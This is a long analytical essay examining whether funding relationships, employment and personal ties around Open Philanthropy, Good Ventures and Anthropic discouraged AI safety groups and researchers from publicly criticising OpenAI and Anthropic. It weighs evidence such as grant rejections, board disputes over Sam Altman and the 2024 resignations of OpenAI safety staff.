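The label "Open Philanthropy grantee" can cover groups with very different ties to the funder. One LessWrong commenter described a range from an independent research group that gets 5% of its money from Open Philanthropy to a group that gets nearly all its money there, works in the same office and has many friends among the funder's allies.

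Suppose two groups each think there is a 10% chance that they would lose their Open Philanthropy funding if they criticized Anthropic. If that funding is 5% of one group's budget and 90% of the other's, their expected losses are 0.5% and 9% of their budgets, and the second group would probably have to close if it lost the money. Its guess about how the funder would react is enough to make its director cautious, even if nobody at the funder has threatened anything.

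Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. As Coefficient explains, this can work like a matching scheme. If a group wants Good Ventures to provide no more than half its budget, each extra dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. This makes the group less dependent on Good Ventures, but it can give the other donors more power than the size of their donations suggests. If one of them withdraws $1 million, the group has to replace it or turn down another $1 million from Good Ventures.

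Money from two listed donors may also come from the same source. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of who gives what, warns that its tables may count some sums twice because Coefficient gives to organizations such as BlueDot that have their own rows. The bulletin considers the double counting too small to change the overall picture.

In the 2024 discussion, the critic recalled that the Alignment Research Center had avoided Open Philanthropy funding for a time because of conflicts of interest, though it had taken a grant in 2022. Muehlhauser said some organizations may prefer funders "without GV/OP's past or present connections" to AI companies and particular grantees, acknowledging that these ties could affect a group's independence, or at least how independent it looked.

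Redwood Research is near the other end of the range. Coefficient awarded it $36.6 million in November 2025, and Berger told Smith that infrastructure of this kind clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. The following summer, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers and helped write the report on the Hugging Face break-in. The large grant did not stop Redwood from putting its name to facts that embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI had asked for the investigation, and Coefficient's awkward ties are mainly to Anthropic. The case is therefore weak evidence of what Redwood would do if Anthropic were in trouble and had not asked for an investigation.

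In a small example closer to the question, the news site Transformer published accusations against Coefficient despite relying on it as its primary funder. The article disclosed the funding and also warned of "group think" if Anthropic's staff gave billions to groups that share their worldview. Journalists, however, have professional reasons to publish such things that research groups lack.

### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

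Moskovitz put his own money into Anthropic's 2021 funding round. In a later EA Forum discussion, one user noted that there was no public record of an Open Philanthropy grant to the company. Another suggested that Moskovitz had invested on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, but said this was speculation.

The couple later moved the stake, which Coacci valued at $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. No newer valuation has appeared, and this one is badly out of date. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion before the fundraising talks of early 2026 (Fortune, 2026). If the $500 million estimate rested on that figure, the stake was about 0.27% of the company. The same fraction of the $1.5 trillion that KSL reported for Anthropic's market debut would be worth about $4.1 billion. Later share issues and any sales would have reduced the fraction. But if the estimate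 rested on an earlier, lower valuation, the stake was a larger fraction and is worth more today.

Moving the shares into a nonprofit weakens any personal financial motive Moskovitz might have to discourage criticism of Anthropic. If the gains stay there, he can't spend them on himself, so a scandal at Anthropic would not make him personally poorer in the usual sense. He might still care about the shares' value, because the more they are worth, the more good he can hope to do with them. Berger has said the shares did not go to his organization, Coefficient, so a fall in their value would not directly reduce its assets, but it could still affect how much the couple felt able to give through other channels.

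The 2021 round raised $124 million in total, so Moskovitz's investment was small compared with his Facebook fortune of many billions. In 2025 the $500 million stake was equal to about 5% of the $10 billion that the couple had placed in their foundation. A financial motive is therefore a poor explanation for a lack of criticism in 2021 or 2022, when little money was involved, but it becomes more plausible as the shares rise in value.

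Tallinn's giving is also some evidence against the idea that an investor will protect his investment. On LessWrong, a critic who thought people around Open Philanthropy were too willing to work with the labs praised Tallinn's fund for supporting groups that want to rally the public against unsafe AI development. Two men with shares in the same company have different reputations among its opponents, so the shares alone can't explain the difference.

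### What the critics say happened

The most direct charge about Anthropic is hearsay. A participant in a LessWrong discussion had heard "a few people in the community" complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety policies "because they are afraid of how it might negatively affect Anthropic". "They" could mean the campaigners, who would then have been censoring themselves, or Open Philanthropy's staff, who would have been discouraging the campaigners.

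A reply asked for specific experiences or cases, and nobody in the discussion supplied one. Their silence is only weak evidence that there were none, because a group still hoping for a grant would have good reason not to answer publicly. But the complaint is hard to rely on, since it is third-hand and gives no name, date or grant.

Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has made a similar accusation under her own name. Transformer reported that she said Coefficient does not fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The lack of funding is consistent with her claim, but it is also consistent with Coefficient's staff thinking that a pause was the wrong policy or that PauseAI US was the wrong group to campaign for it. She has a known grievance and a reason to follow the matter closely, but she offered no document or conversation that would distinguish between these explanations.

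In October 2023, Politico suggested that AI policy fellows in government from a program called Horizon might sympathize with the big labs because their funder had ties to those labs. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would particularly burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so would help smaller competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, disagreed because he thought any limits on who could work on risky AI would keep today's leading companies ahead.

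They were arguing about who would gain from a policy, not whether anyone kept quiet about a lab. A funder paying a fellow's salary is a tie, but to show that it changed anything, Politico would have needed evidence such as a bill that a fellow weakened to benefit a lab, or advice to a senator that an aide without the fellowship would not have given. The article annoyed many readers on the EA Forum, but one defended its interest in Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and family connections. The same reader suspected, with about 70% confidence, that Horizon would look no riskier than other foundation-backed programs in Washington in an honest comparison.

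Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he gave Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Elizabeth Van Nostrand a more detailed account of how the main funder's wishes might limit its grantees. He said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this put a "straight jacket" on what Open Philanthropy could support. According to Habryka, a project had to be both good and *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to explain why a less obvious project was safe.

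If Habryka is right, a program officer might drop an awkward proposal before Moskovitz or Tuna saw it. Nobody would have to refuse it, and the applicant might never learn why it wasn't funded. An applicant planning an angry public campaign against a company would have reason to worry. But the same filter could work against a group that looked like a lab's mouthpiece, since associating with it could also embarrass the donor. Habryka's main claim is about reputation in general and doesn't establish that Moskovitz wanted to protect OpenAI or Anthropic.

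Habryka is also hostile to Open Philanthropy. In a later comment, he wrote that he thought its overall effect was bad even apart from the limits Good Ventures imposed. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), Telleen-Lawton warned that the episode was "pretty one sided". The hosts had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, and it sent a written response, which they read at the end.

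Some public facts fit part of his story. Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise. The critic in the November 2024 discussion thought that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well reduce an applicant's chances of funding, and that criticizing Open Philanthropy would also hurt, though much less. This was a guess about criticizing funders, not labs. But a grantee who had watched colleagues lose funding without warning might have become more careful about criticizing anyone, including the labs.

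### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser had opened that discussion to correct what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate safety and security precautions, and that people should criticize specific reckless behavior and protect whistleblowers. He said that several grantees regularly criticized the companies in their official communications, as did many senior employees of grantees, but he thought this "happens too infrequently".

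Muehlhauser's testimony is useful because it goes partly against his own side. He had also sat on Anthropic's board, so one might have expected him to be gentler. If the people recommending AI policy grants wanted more criticism, then a grantee who kept quiet to please them had misjudged them. The grantee may still have been thinking of Good Ventures, whose views Muehlhauser could not speak for in the same way. His statement also named no company, so it narrowly fails the standard that a public criticism must fault a named lab.

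He added that grantees often proposed rules that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose, and that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic assumptions about catastrophic risk. He also warned that it had turned down particular applicants for reasons other than most of those he had heard guessed. Applicants could hardly check this, because the reasons they received were often brief.

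Good Ventures, the largest funder in the field, had a preference about its grantees' politics that became public because a reader asked about it. Muehlhauser had written that his team often recommended conservative policy groups "to several funders", and the reader noticed that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures was among them. He then confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy some time earlier that it did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He considered the boundaries fuzzy and said that other donors had money available for good proposals. Nobody has shown that Good Ventures had a similar preference about criticizing labs, but the lack of a stated policy isn't enough to rule one out.

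### The 32 examples

Some readers doubted that grantees criticized the companies as often as Muehlhauser suggested. He followed up with a "convenience sample," collected by a colleague, of examples involving Open Philanthropy staff and grantees. It contained 32 links: 29 posts on X, one post on the Alignment Forum (a site for technical safety research), the Future of Life Institute's 2024 AI safety index, and an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks.

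After a question from the critic, Muehlhauser withdrew two of the X posts. Both were by journalists at Vox's Future Perfect section, which Open Philanthropy had not funded. He offered a similar post by a grantee as a substitute. The critic had also asked about a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, but Muehlhauser kept the researcher on the list because Open Philanthropy had previously funded the center.

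The ID number of an X post records when its author published it. Dividing the number by 2²² gives the time in milliseconds since early on 4 November 2010. Applied to the 29 posts, this produces a lopsided calendar:

| Date of the X posts | Number |
|---|---|
| February and March 2024 | 2 |
| 17 May to 6 June 2024 | 13 |
| August to mid-September 2024 | 2 |
| 25 September to 1 October 2024 | 9 |
| Late October to 27 December 2024 | 3 |

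Of the 29 posts, 27 date from 17 May 2024 or later, or 25 of 27 once the two mistakes are removed. None is from before 2024. Three-quarters of the posts fall into two short bursts, the first in the weeks after Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, when criticism of the company was already in the news. The last post shows that Muehlhauser shared the list at least a month after his original statement.

A few people supplied much of the material. The 29 posts came from 18 accounts, and Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI, wrote six of them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote one, dated 18 May 2024. All the X posts come from individuals' accounts. They are decent evidence that senior people at grantees criticized the labs, but very little evidence that grantee organizations did so in official communications.

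The Future of Life Institute's index, which graded named companies on safety, is the closest thing on the list to an official publication. The institute had received $1 million from Moskovitz and Tuna's giving, according to Coacci. But the list included the index because several grantees had served as graders, so it is unclear how much each would have been willing to say alone. At least one entry, the Alignment Forum post, concerned Anthropic specifically, discussing its research into the inner workings of its models.

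The list is good evidence that in 2024 a person could take Open Philanthropy's money, or work there, and criticize a leading lab under their own name. It can't show how common this was, because whoever compiled it was looking for examples and had no reason to record grantees who said nothing. It also can't show that people were silent before May 2024, because a colleague searching at the end of the year would naturally find recent posts first. A fair comparison of the two periods would require searching all the statements of a fixed set of grantees from, say, 2021 to 2024, using the same method throughout.

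### Has criticism of a lab cost anyone a grant?

There is no known documented case of Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures or Tallinn's fund refusing or withdrawing a grant because the applicant had criticized OpenAI or Anthropic. Elmore alleges something similar, but there is no evidence beyond the allegation.

The best evidence of actual refusals comes from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. In 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, published the messages in which funders had turned it down. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy thinking but wrote that its likely impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for nonprofits of its type, which can lobby more freely but get less favorable tax treatment. It also doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak. Longview Philanthropy, which advises other large donors, told the group that its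 donors could not afford to fund every promising policy project.

Tallinn's fund forwarded comments from the people who score its applications, one of whom admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington had said. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA grantmaker, sent a form letter. One of its managers later told Green-Lowe that the group seemed to be confusing unreliable AI products with AI that might wipe out humanity, and might give up honesty for political influence. If anything, that manager feared the group would be too accommodating.

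None of these messages mentions criticism of a lab, and Green-Lowe didn't claim that such criticism was the hidden reason. He blamed a preference for research over advocacy. By his count, funders' AI safety teams had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate, and the field of US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. If grantmakers support the kind of work they understand best, public campaigners will struggle to raise money even if nobody objects to what they say about OpenAI. There would still be fewer people paid to pressure companies.

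Green-Lowe's main complaint was that funders didn't score applications against written criteria. At the Long-Term Future Fund, an investigator gives each application a score from −5 to +5, other managers may add theirs, and the fund pays if the average is above a threshold, which was 2.9. The fund has no fixed list of what earns or loses points. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria, such as an applicant's track record and strategic judgment, but said it weighed them "holistically". Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish points for each criterion and explain any exceptions, as he had done for five years when he helped counties award grants for homelessness services.

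A funder could penalize criticism without leaving any record of it, so the absence of a documented case is only limited reassurance. Suppose a manager dislikes a group's attacks on Anthropic and gives it a 2 instead of a 4, perhaps without noticing why. With one other score of 3, the average falls from 3.5 to 2.5, and the group loses the grant. The rejection letter would look the same as a rejection on the merits. Written criteria wouldn't entirely prevent this, but the manager would have to name the criterion the group had failed, and the group could dispute it.

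Funders also refuse grants for many ordinary reasons. In December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* listed work that the main funder was leaving to others or not fully funding. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, and many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear to be under an American organization's influence. Other groups did not meet the funder's standard, which the writer thought was sometimes a misjudgment.

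The same post said that Open Philanthropy did fund technical nonprofits such as FAR AI, though probably too little, partly because it had trouble hiring grantmakers for that area. Gleave, who runs FAR AI, had criticized the labs repeatedly under his own name, and all six of his posts on Muehlhauser's list date from February to August 2024. Open Philanthropy was still supporting FAR AI at the end of that year. This one case can't rule out less visible penalties for other groups, such as smaller grants or slower decisions. One way to look for them would be to compare how often funders renewed grants to groups that had criticized the labs and to similar groups that had said nothing about them.

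## Did jobs, friendships and family ties discourage criticism?

Some leaders of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, lived with, married or later worked for people who built the models. The best primary source is the 2017 account of its grant to OpenAI. There, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

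These relationships may have affected the reasoning behind the grant. Open Philanthropy had concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its description of a lab worth joining, a judgment it said rested "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It did not say which advisers it meant, but two of its technical advisers worked at OpenAI. If it relied on those two, they were assessing their own employer, though they may well have been right, since few people knew the field better.

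### From the funder to Anthropic

The Amodeis co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, according to its *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. So for about two years, a leader of the field's largest funder was married to a founder of a lab that his grantees might have wanted to criticize. He later moved to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his work no longer involved much grantmaking.

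Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, and the company did not announce it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the move a month later in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. He was working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and reporting to one of his wife's co-founders.

The household's financial stake is now very large. Daniela Amodei holds about 241.4 million shares, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, and most of the other founders hold nearly as many. If the founders' $112 billion in charitable pledges covers 80% of seven roughly equal stakes, each stake is worth about $20 billion, and each founder would keep about $4 billion. The stake, like Moskovitz's investment, was worth far less in 2021.

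Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he set out his reasons, his doubts and the terms he had agreed for writing in public. The essay is unusually good first-hand evidence because he discusses most of the ways such a job might compromise him.

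### The charity leaders on Anthropic's trust

Several people from EA-linked charities have also had a formal role in overseeing Anthropic, as trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds Class T shares, which have no economic value but let the trustees elect some of the company's directors. The number of those directors was to grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023), and by October 2026 the trustees were entitled to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). They can also remove the directors they elect, but they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

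In early 2025 the trust had three members, all of whom had led charities with EA links. Its membership has since changed a great deal. The table shows the EA-linked trustees and those who were serving on 21 October 2026, as listed in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Left in April 2024 |
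| Zach Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Serving in early 2025, gone by October 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a charity GiveWell has long supported | Serving in early 2025, gone by October 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, former managing director of GiveWell | Since June 2023, now chair |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Serving in October 2026 |
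| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

One seat was empty. Of the four people serving, only Shah had made part of his career in EA-linked charities.

A trustee who thinks Anthropic is behaving badly can press its leaders in private and help replace directors, which is a reason not to criticize it publicly. Karnofsky had a similar reason as a director of OpenAI. Robinson is the trustee whose restraint would have mattered most, because he ran the movement's main community-building organization while helping to oversee Anthropic. Bahl's charity works on global health, so there is little reason to expect it to comment on AI companies. There is no documented case of either trustee withholding a criticism.

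The trust's rules remove some of the motives for protecting the company. Trustees may not own Anthropic shares, and their pay can't depend on its profits, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each receives $400,000 a year, except Shah, who receives $425,000 as chair. Trustees choose their own successors, so managers have no obvious way to remove a trustee who complains. But the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check what it allows a trustee to disclose.

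Trustees may also have less power than the arrangement suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, a safety advocate who gives up public criticism for a seat on the trust gains less influence than the seat appears to offer.

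### Friends, future employers and colleagues

Many people allege that safety researchers avoid attacking their friends, but first-hand accounts of someone dropping a particular criticism for that reason are missing. Carlsmith's essay does show how friendship can affect a judgment before anyone decides what to say. When he considered whether it could be right to work for a lab that does more harm than good, he relied partly on an intuition about people he knew, and he named two safety researchers at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez. Knowing them gave him evidence about their work and goodwill toward them, both of which a critic who knew nobody at Anthropic would have lacked.

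Someone who runs an AI safety program was harsher in a comment on a Transformer article about the field's insularity, arguing that well-meaning researchers around Dario Amodei had made the rapid scaling-up of OpenAI's models look safer than it was. The commenter said the community would have immediately recognized the same work as reckless if "accelerationists at Meta" had done it. The commenter knew the community well but was guessing at other people's reasons. Another reader thought the article's description of the field was a few years out of date, because training programs now recruit far outside EA, for example through LinkedIn advertisements.

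Reluctance to criticize a possible employer could affect many more people, since Anthropic hires so many from the field. Carlsmith listed several costs of this concentration of people at Anthropic, including the worry that it was "messing with people's willingness to speak out against Anthropic in particular", and called the overall concern real. He had spent years at the main funder and was well placed to notice such reluctance, but he was reporting a worry about other people and gave no example.

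His own hiring is some evidence against it. Before starting the job, he wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing, or playing an important role in, human extinction or disempowerment. He showed the essay to the company's communications staff before publishing it. Harsh warnings about AI don't disqualify an applicant, at least not one with his reputation. A junior researcher who had accused Anthropic of breaking a specific promise might be treated differently, and the best evidence would come from such applicants, including those Anthropic rejected.

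A job at Anthropic also comes with shares. One LessWrong reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting them, when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was too dangerous to train further or release. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares fall, but he conceded "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

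The ban on owning shares did not stop one trustee from taking a job at the company he oversaw. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then headed the Carnegie Endowment, had joined the trust. Kahn reported that he left it in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he had gone easy on the company as a trustee.

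Colleagues can also change a person's mind, so that the person no longer has any private criticism to suppress. Carlsmith wrote that people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they readily absorb the views of those around them. He planned to stay in touch with people who saw AI differently, but he would not promise to resist every shift towards his colleagues' opinions, because he might learn that they were right.

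This is a first-hand account of a risk he foresaw, and it can't show that his views have since changed. But readers can compare his later work with it. In 2025 he put the chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought no lab had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to try. If he later became much more optimistic, readers could ask what new evidence had persuaded him. Readers can't make this comparison for the many people who joined a lab without writing down what they believed.

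### The quiet departures of 2020 and 2021

The people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic are a useful test of whether jobs discouraged criticism, because they had seen OpenAI from the inside and no longer needed to please it to stay employed. Yet in a later EA Forum discussion, one participant was surprised that nearly all of OpenAI's safety team had gone to Anthropic, and found the reasons "fairly opaque" despite trying to keep up. Another agreed that most of the team had left.

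The later accounts are short. Mathews and Goldman wrote that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI under Sam Altman was focusing too much on commercial products and giving safety research less weight. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) mentions disagreements over AI safety, and Mint mentions disagreements over how to build AI. These are journalists' summaries, written at least four years after the founders left. They describe the general dispute, but none identifies a decision at OpenAI that the founders considered dangerous.

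Loyalty to former colleagues is a more plausible reason for the Anthropic founders' reluctance to criticize OpenAI than hope of a job there, since they were starting a competitor. They may also have had legal reasons, such as non-disparagement agreements, or commercial ones, because a new company that attacks its founders' old employer looks self-interested. Or they may have thought OpenAI was making mistakes but not behaving badly enough to denounce.

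Whatever the reason, their reticence made it harder for others to criticize OpenAI. Safety groups without anyone inside the company could see that its safety staff had left, but not what had alarmed them. Karnofsky, an OpenAI director married to one of Anthropic's founders, probably knew more than most, but confidentiality and ordinary discretion about a spouse's work would both have discouraged him from publishing it. One well-connected person's silence can leave many others without the facts, even if nobody pressures them not to criticize.

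The departures also meant that many of the field's friendships were now with people at Anthropic instead of OpenAI. If safety groups now criticize OpenAI more freely, those friendships could be a reason, as well as Anthropic's money.

### Disclosure and recusal

In August 2017, five months after it published the OpenAI disclosure, Open Philanthropy stopped disclosing relationships publicly by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand a grant. Staff still had to report their relationships internally, but outsiders could no longer count how many grants went to friends or relatives of staff. If Open Philanthropy had made the OpenAI grant a year later, readers might not have learned from its write-up that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister.

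Open Philanthropy's stated reason was that some disclosures intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. The concern has some basis, since someone who had tried to recruit leaders for EA organizations wrote on the EA Forum that some candidates had declined partly because they did not want people there discussing their personal lives. But a funder can protect a junior employee's privacy and still disclose the relationships of its executive director, who has far more influence over where the money goes.

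Having staff with conflicts of interest withdraw from grant decisions might have made up for the loss of public disclosure, but Open Philanthropy's policy did not require it, according to one commenter on the forum. Staff considered such conflicts internally before making a grant. That could work well if colleagues were willing to challenge each other, though outsiders had no way to tell.

Even strict rules on grants would do little about missing criticism. A funder can ask Karnofsky to withdraw from a decision about a grant to OpenAI, but organizations seldom formally decide not to criticize a lab, so there is often no decision to withdraw from. A funder's policy also doesn't cover a grantee's researcher whose housemate works at Anthropic. Speakers can disclose such ties themselves, as Carlsmith did when he published his terms of employment and METR did when it mentioned its staff's social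 ties to the labs. Disclosure lets readers discount praise, but it doesn't reveal criticism that someone decided not to write.

### Do people close to a lab make better critics?

There is a serious case for having critics inside the labs. Carlsmith had heard that Anthropic's culture suffered from groupthink and overconfidence about its own commitment to safety. He found this hard to judge from outside and planned to decide after seeing the company up close. An employee who reached a negative conclusion could explain it in more detail than an outsider and would be harder to dismiss as ignorant.

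At least two Anthropic employees have publicly criticized the company. Carlsmith did so under his own name as a new employee. He wrote that it was bad that Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement agreements, and that a senior colleague's first public comment about them was misleading. He also wrote that if Anthropic had promised early investors not to push the frontier of AI and then broken that promise, this would be a reason to trust its other safety commitments less. Another employee wrote on the EA Forum that the company should be less evasive about its links to EA.

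But Carlsmith published his essay before he started work at Anthropic, and it offered his judgment of controversies that were already public, with no new facts from inside the company. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he can write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He needs the company's approval to write about his own work there, the subject he will have the most to tell outsiders about. He said he would see being unable to write what he wanted as a strong reason to leave, but that he did not consider it his duty to speak out whenever he disagreed with Anthropic.

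The employee who complained of evasiveness expected people who have never worked at Anthropic to cause nearly all of the harm that EA does to the company. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that critics inside Anthropic have not replaced those outside it.

Employees can also criticize rival labs, whose goodwill they may not need. Carlsmith wrote that he would be less comfortable working at some of Anthropic's competitors, but he named none, so this was not public criticism of a particular lab. Dario Amodei has been more combative, and Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* described him as feuding with industry counterparts in 2025. He knows the industry from inside and has no job at OpenAI to lose. But his company gains when customers lose faith in its competitors, so readers need to check his criticisms against evidence from people without that interest.

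## What changed when people left OpenAI in 2023 and 2024?

Helen Toner criticized OpenAI in a paper while she sat on its board. She had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to a think tank at Georgetown University, and she became an OpenAI director in 2021. The aftermath of her paper is the best record of the consequences a board member could face for mildly criticizing the lab in public.

### The paper that angered Altman

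Toner's think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *Decoding Intentions*, which she co-wrote, in October 2023. The paper is mainly about how governments can make their intentions on AI believable. Its central idea is the costly signal, a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if it doesn't follow through. There are four kinds. A government can tie its hands with a public promise, or sink costs at the start, for example by building test facilities. It can also accept installment costs, which come later, such as continuing inspections, or reducible costs, which it bears at once but may recover over time.

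OpenAI and Anthropic came up only in a case study of how companies release language models, and CSET's summary names neither. OpenAI had published a "system card" on GPT-4's risks alongside the model. Toner and her colleagues saw this as a real attempt to signal responsibility but thought OpenAI's other actions had overshadowed it. After ChatGPT appeared, Google created a fast track through its safety and ethics reviews. Critics also faulted OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of data labelers, and how easily users got around its safety controls.

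Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Toner and her colleagues wrote that by waiting, Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not get back.

Altman complained to Toner about her paper. In an email reported by the New York Times and relayed by Futurism, he said it had put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation into a data breach. Toner told the board that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased things better. Altman then tried to get her off the board by playing its members against each other, according to New Yorker reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Two people familiar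 with the board told TIME that he had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner out. Someone familiar with Altman's side conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had tried to manipulate anyone.

It's unclear how much Altman was reacting to the criticism itself. The directors had been feuding for over a year, notably about who should replace departed members, according to New York Times reporting that Willison summarized in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. The board had only six members, so removing Toner would have shifted the balance of power. Even so, other directors could see that a few critical pages in a policy paper had given Altman a chance to seek her removal.

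### A board that would not give its reasons

Four of the six directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023: Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples when asked. People familiar with their thinking said they felt bound by confidentiality. The directors had also planned the firing in secret, because they expected Altman to do whatever he could to undermine them once he knew.

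Others offered their own explanations for Altman's firing. Some guessed that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

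The silence probably hurt the board. TIME reported that senior OpenAI leaders had brought complaints about Altman to the directors, who therefore expected more support from inside the company. Some staff might have hesitated to sign the threat to quit if they had known about these complaints. But Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, was already working to bring Altman back, so a fuller explanation might still have failed.

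Safety groups also had little evidence to cite, because defenders of the directors could not point to any single thing Altman had done. Semafor described an industry backlash against EA's influence. Toner said the dispute was mostly about honesty and denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. The researchers who later founded Anthropic had also reportedly asked the board to remove Altman, but had kept that complaint private.

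Toner revealed her reasons gradually. In a December 2023 interview, she still declined to discuss specific incidents, but said an OpenAI lawyer had pressured her. She said the lawyer told her that firing Altman might bring down the company and that she would breach her legal duties unless she resigned immediately.

She said much more in May 2024, after OpenAI's investigation of the episode had closed. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and sometimes lying to it. She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter. She said they had already been talking seriously about firing Altman when the dispute over her paper began. If so, her harsher criticism in 2024 came from views she already held in 2023, and confidentiality and the investigation explain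 the delay better than a change of mind does.

Sutskever's case took longer to emerge. He had compiled memos for the board from internal messages and personnel documents, and one reportedly opened with the word "Lying". Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* described the memos after the New Yorker reported on them in 2026. Yet when Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AI. He may have been holding back, or may have changed his mind, since he had said within days of the firing that he regretted his part in it.

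### Three people who left in spring 2024

Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, predicted that Altman's return would make people at AI companies less willing to speak out. Within six months, several former OpenAI employees had spoken out.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign its exit agreement so he would stay free to criticize the company. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least about 85% of his family's net worth. At the time, he had no assurance that OpenAI would let him keep any of it.

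Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with Sutskever, complained publicly on 17 May. The team was supposed to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and Leike had concluded that OpenAI's managers would not give it the resources they had promised. OpenAI dissolved the team after he left.

In July 2023, OpenAI had pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, for use over four years. A commenter on the EA Forum called this a "huge commitment". The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman replied that it might amount to little by 2027. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, for example, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 1.25% of the total four years later. Another participant had heard OpenAI employees complain that the team already had too much computing power. Outsiders needed someone like Leike to tell them whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

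Leike was a prominent researcher with good prospects elsewhere, and he joined Anthropic on 28 May. Anthropic stood to gain from his criticism of OpenAI, though that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

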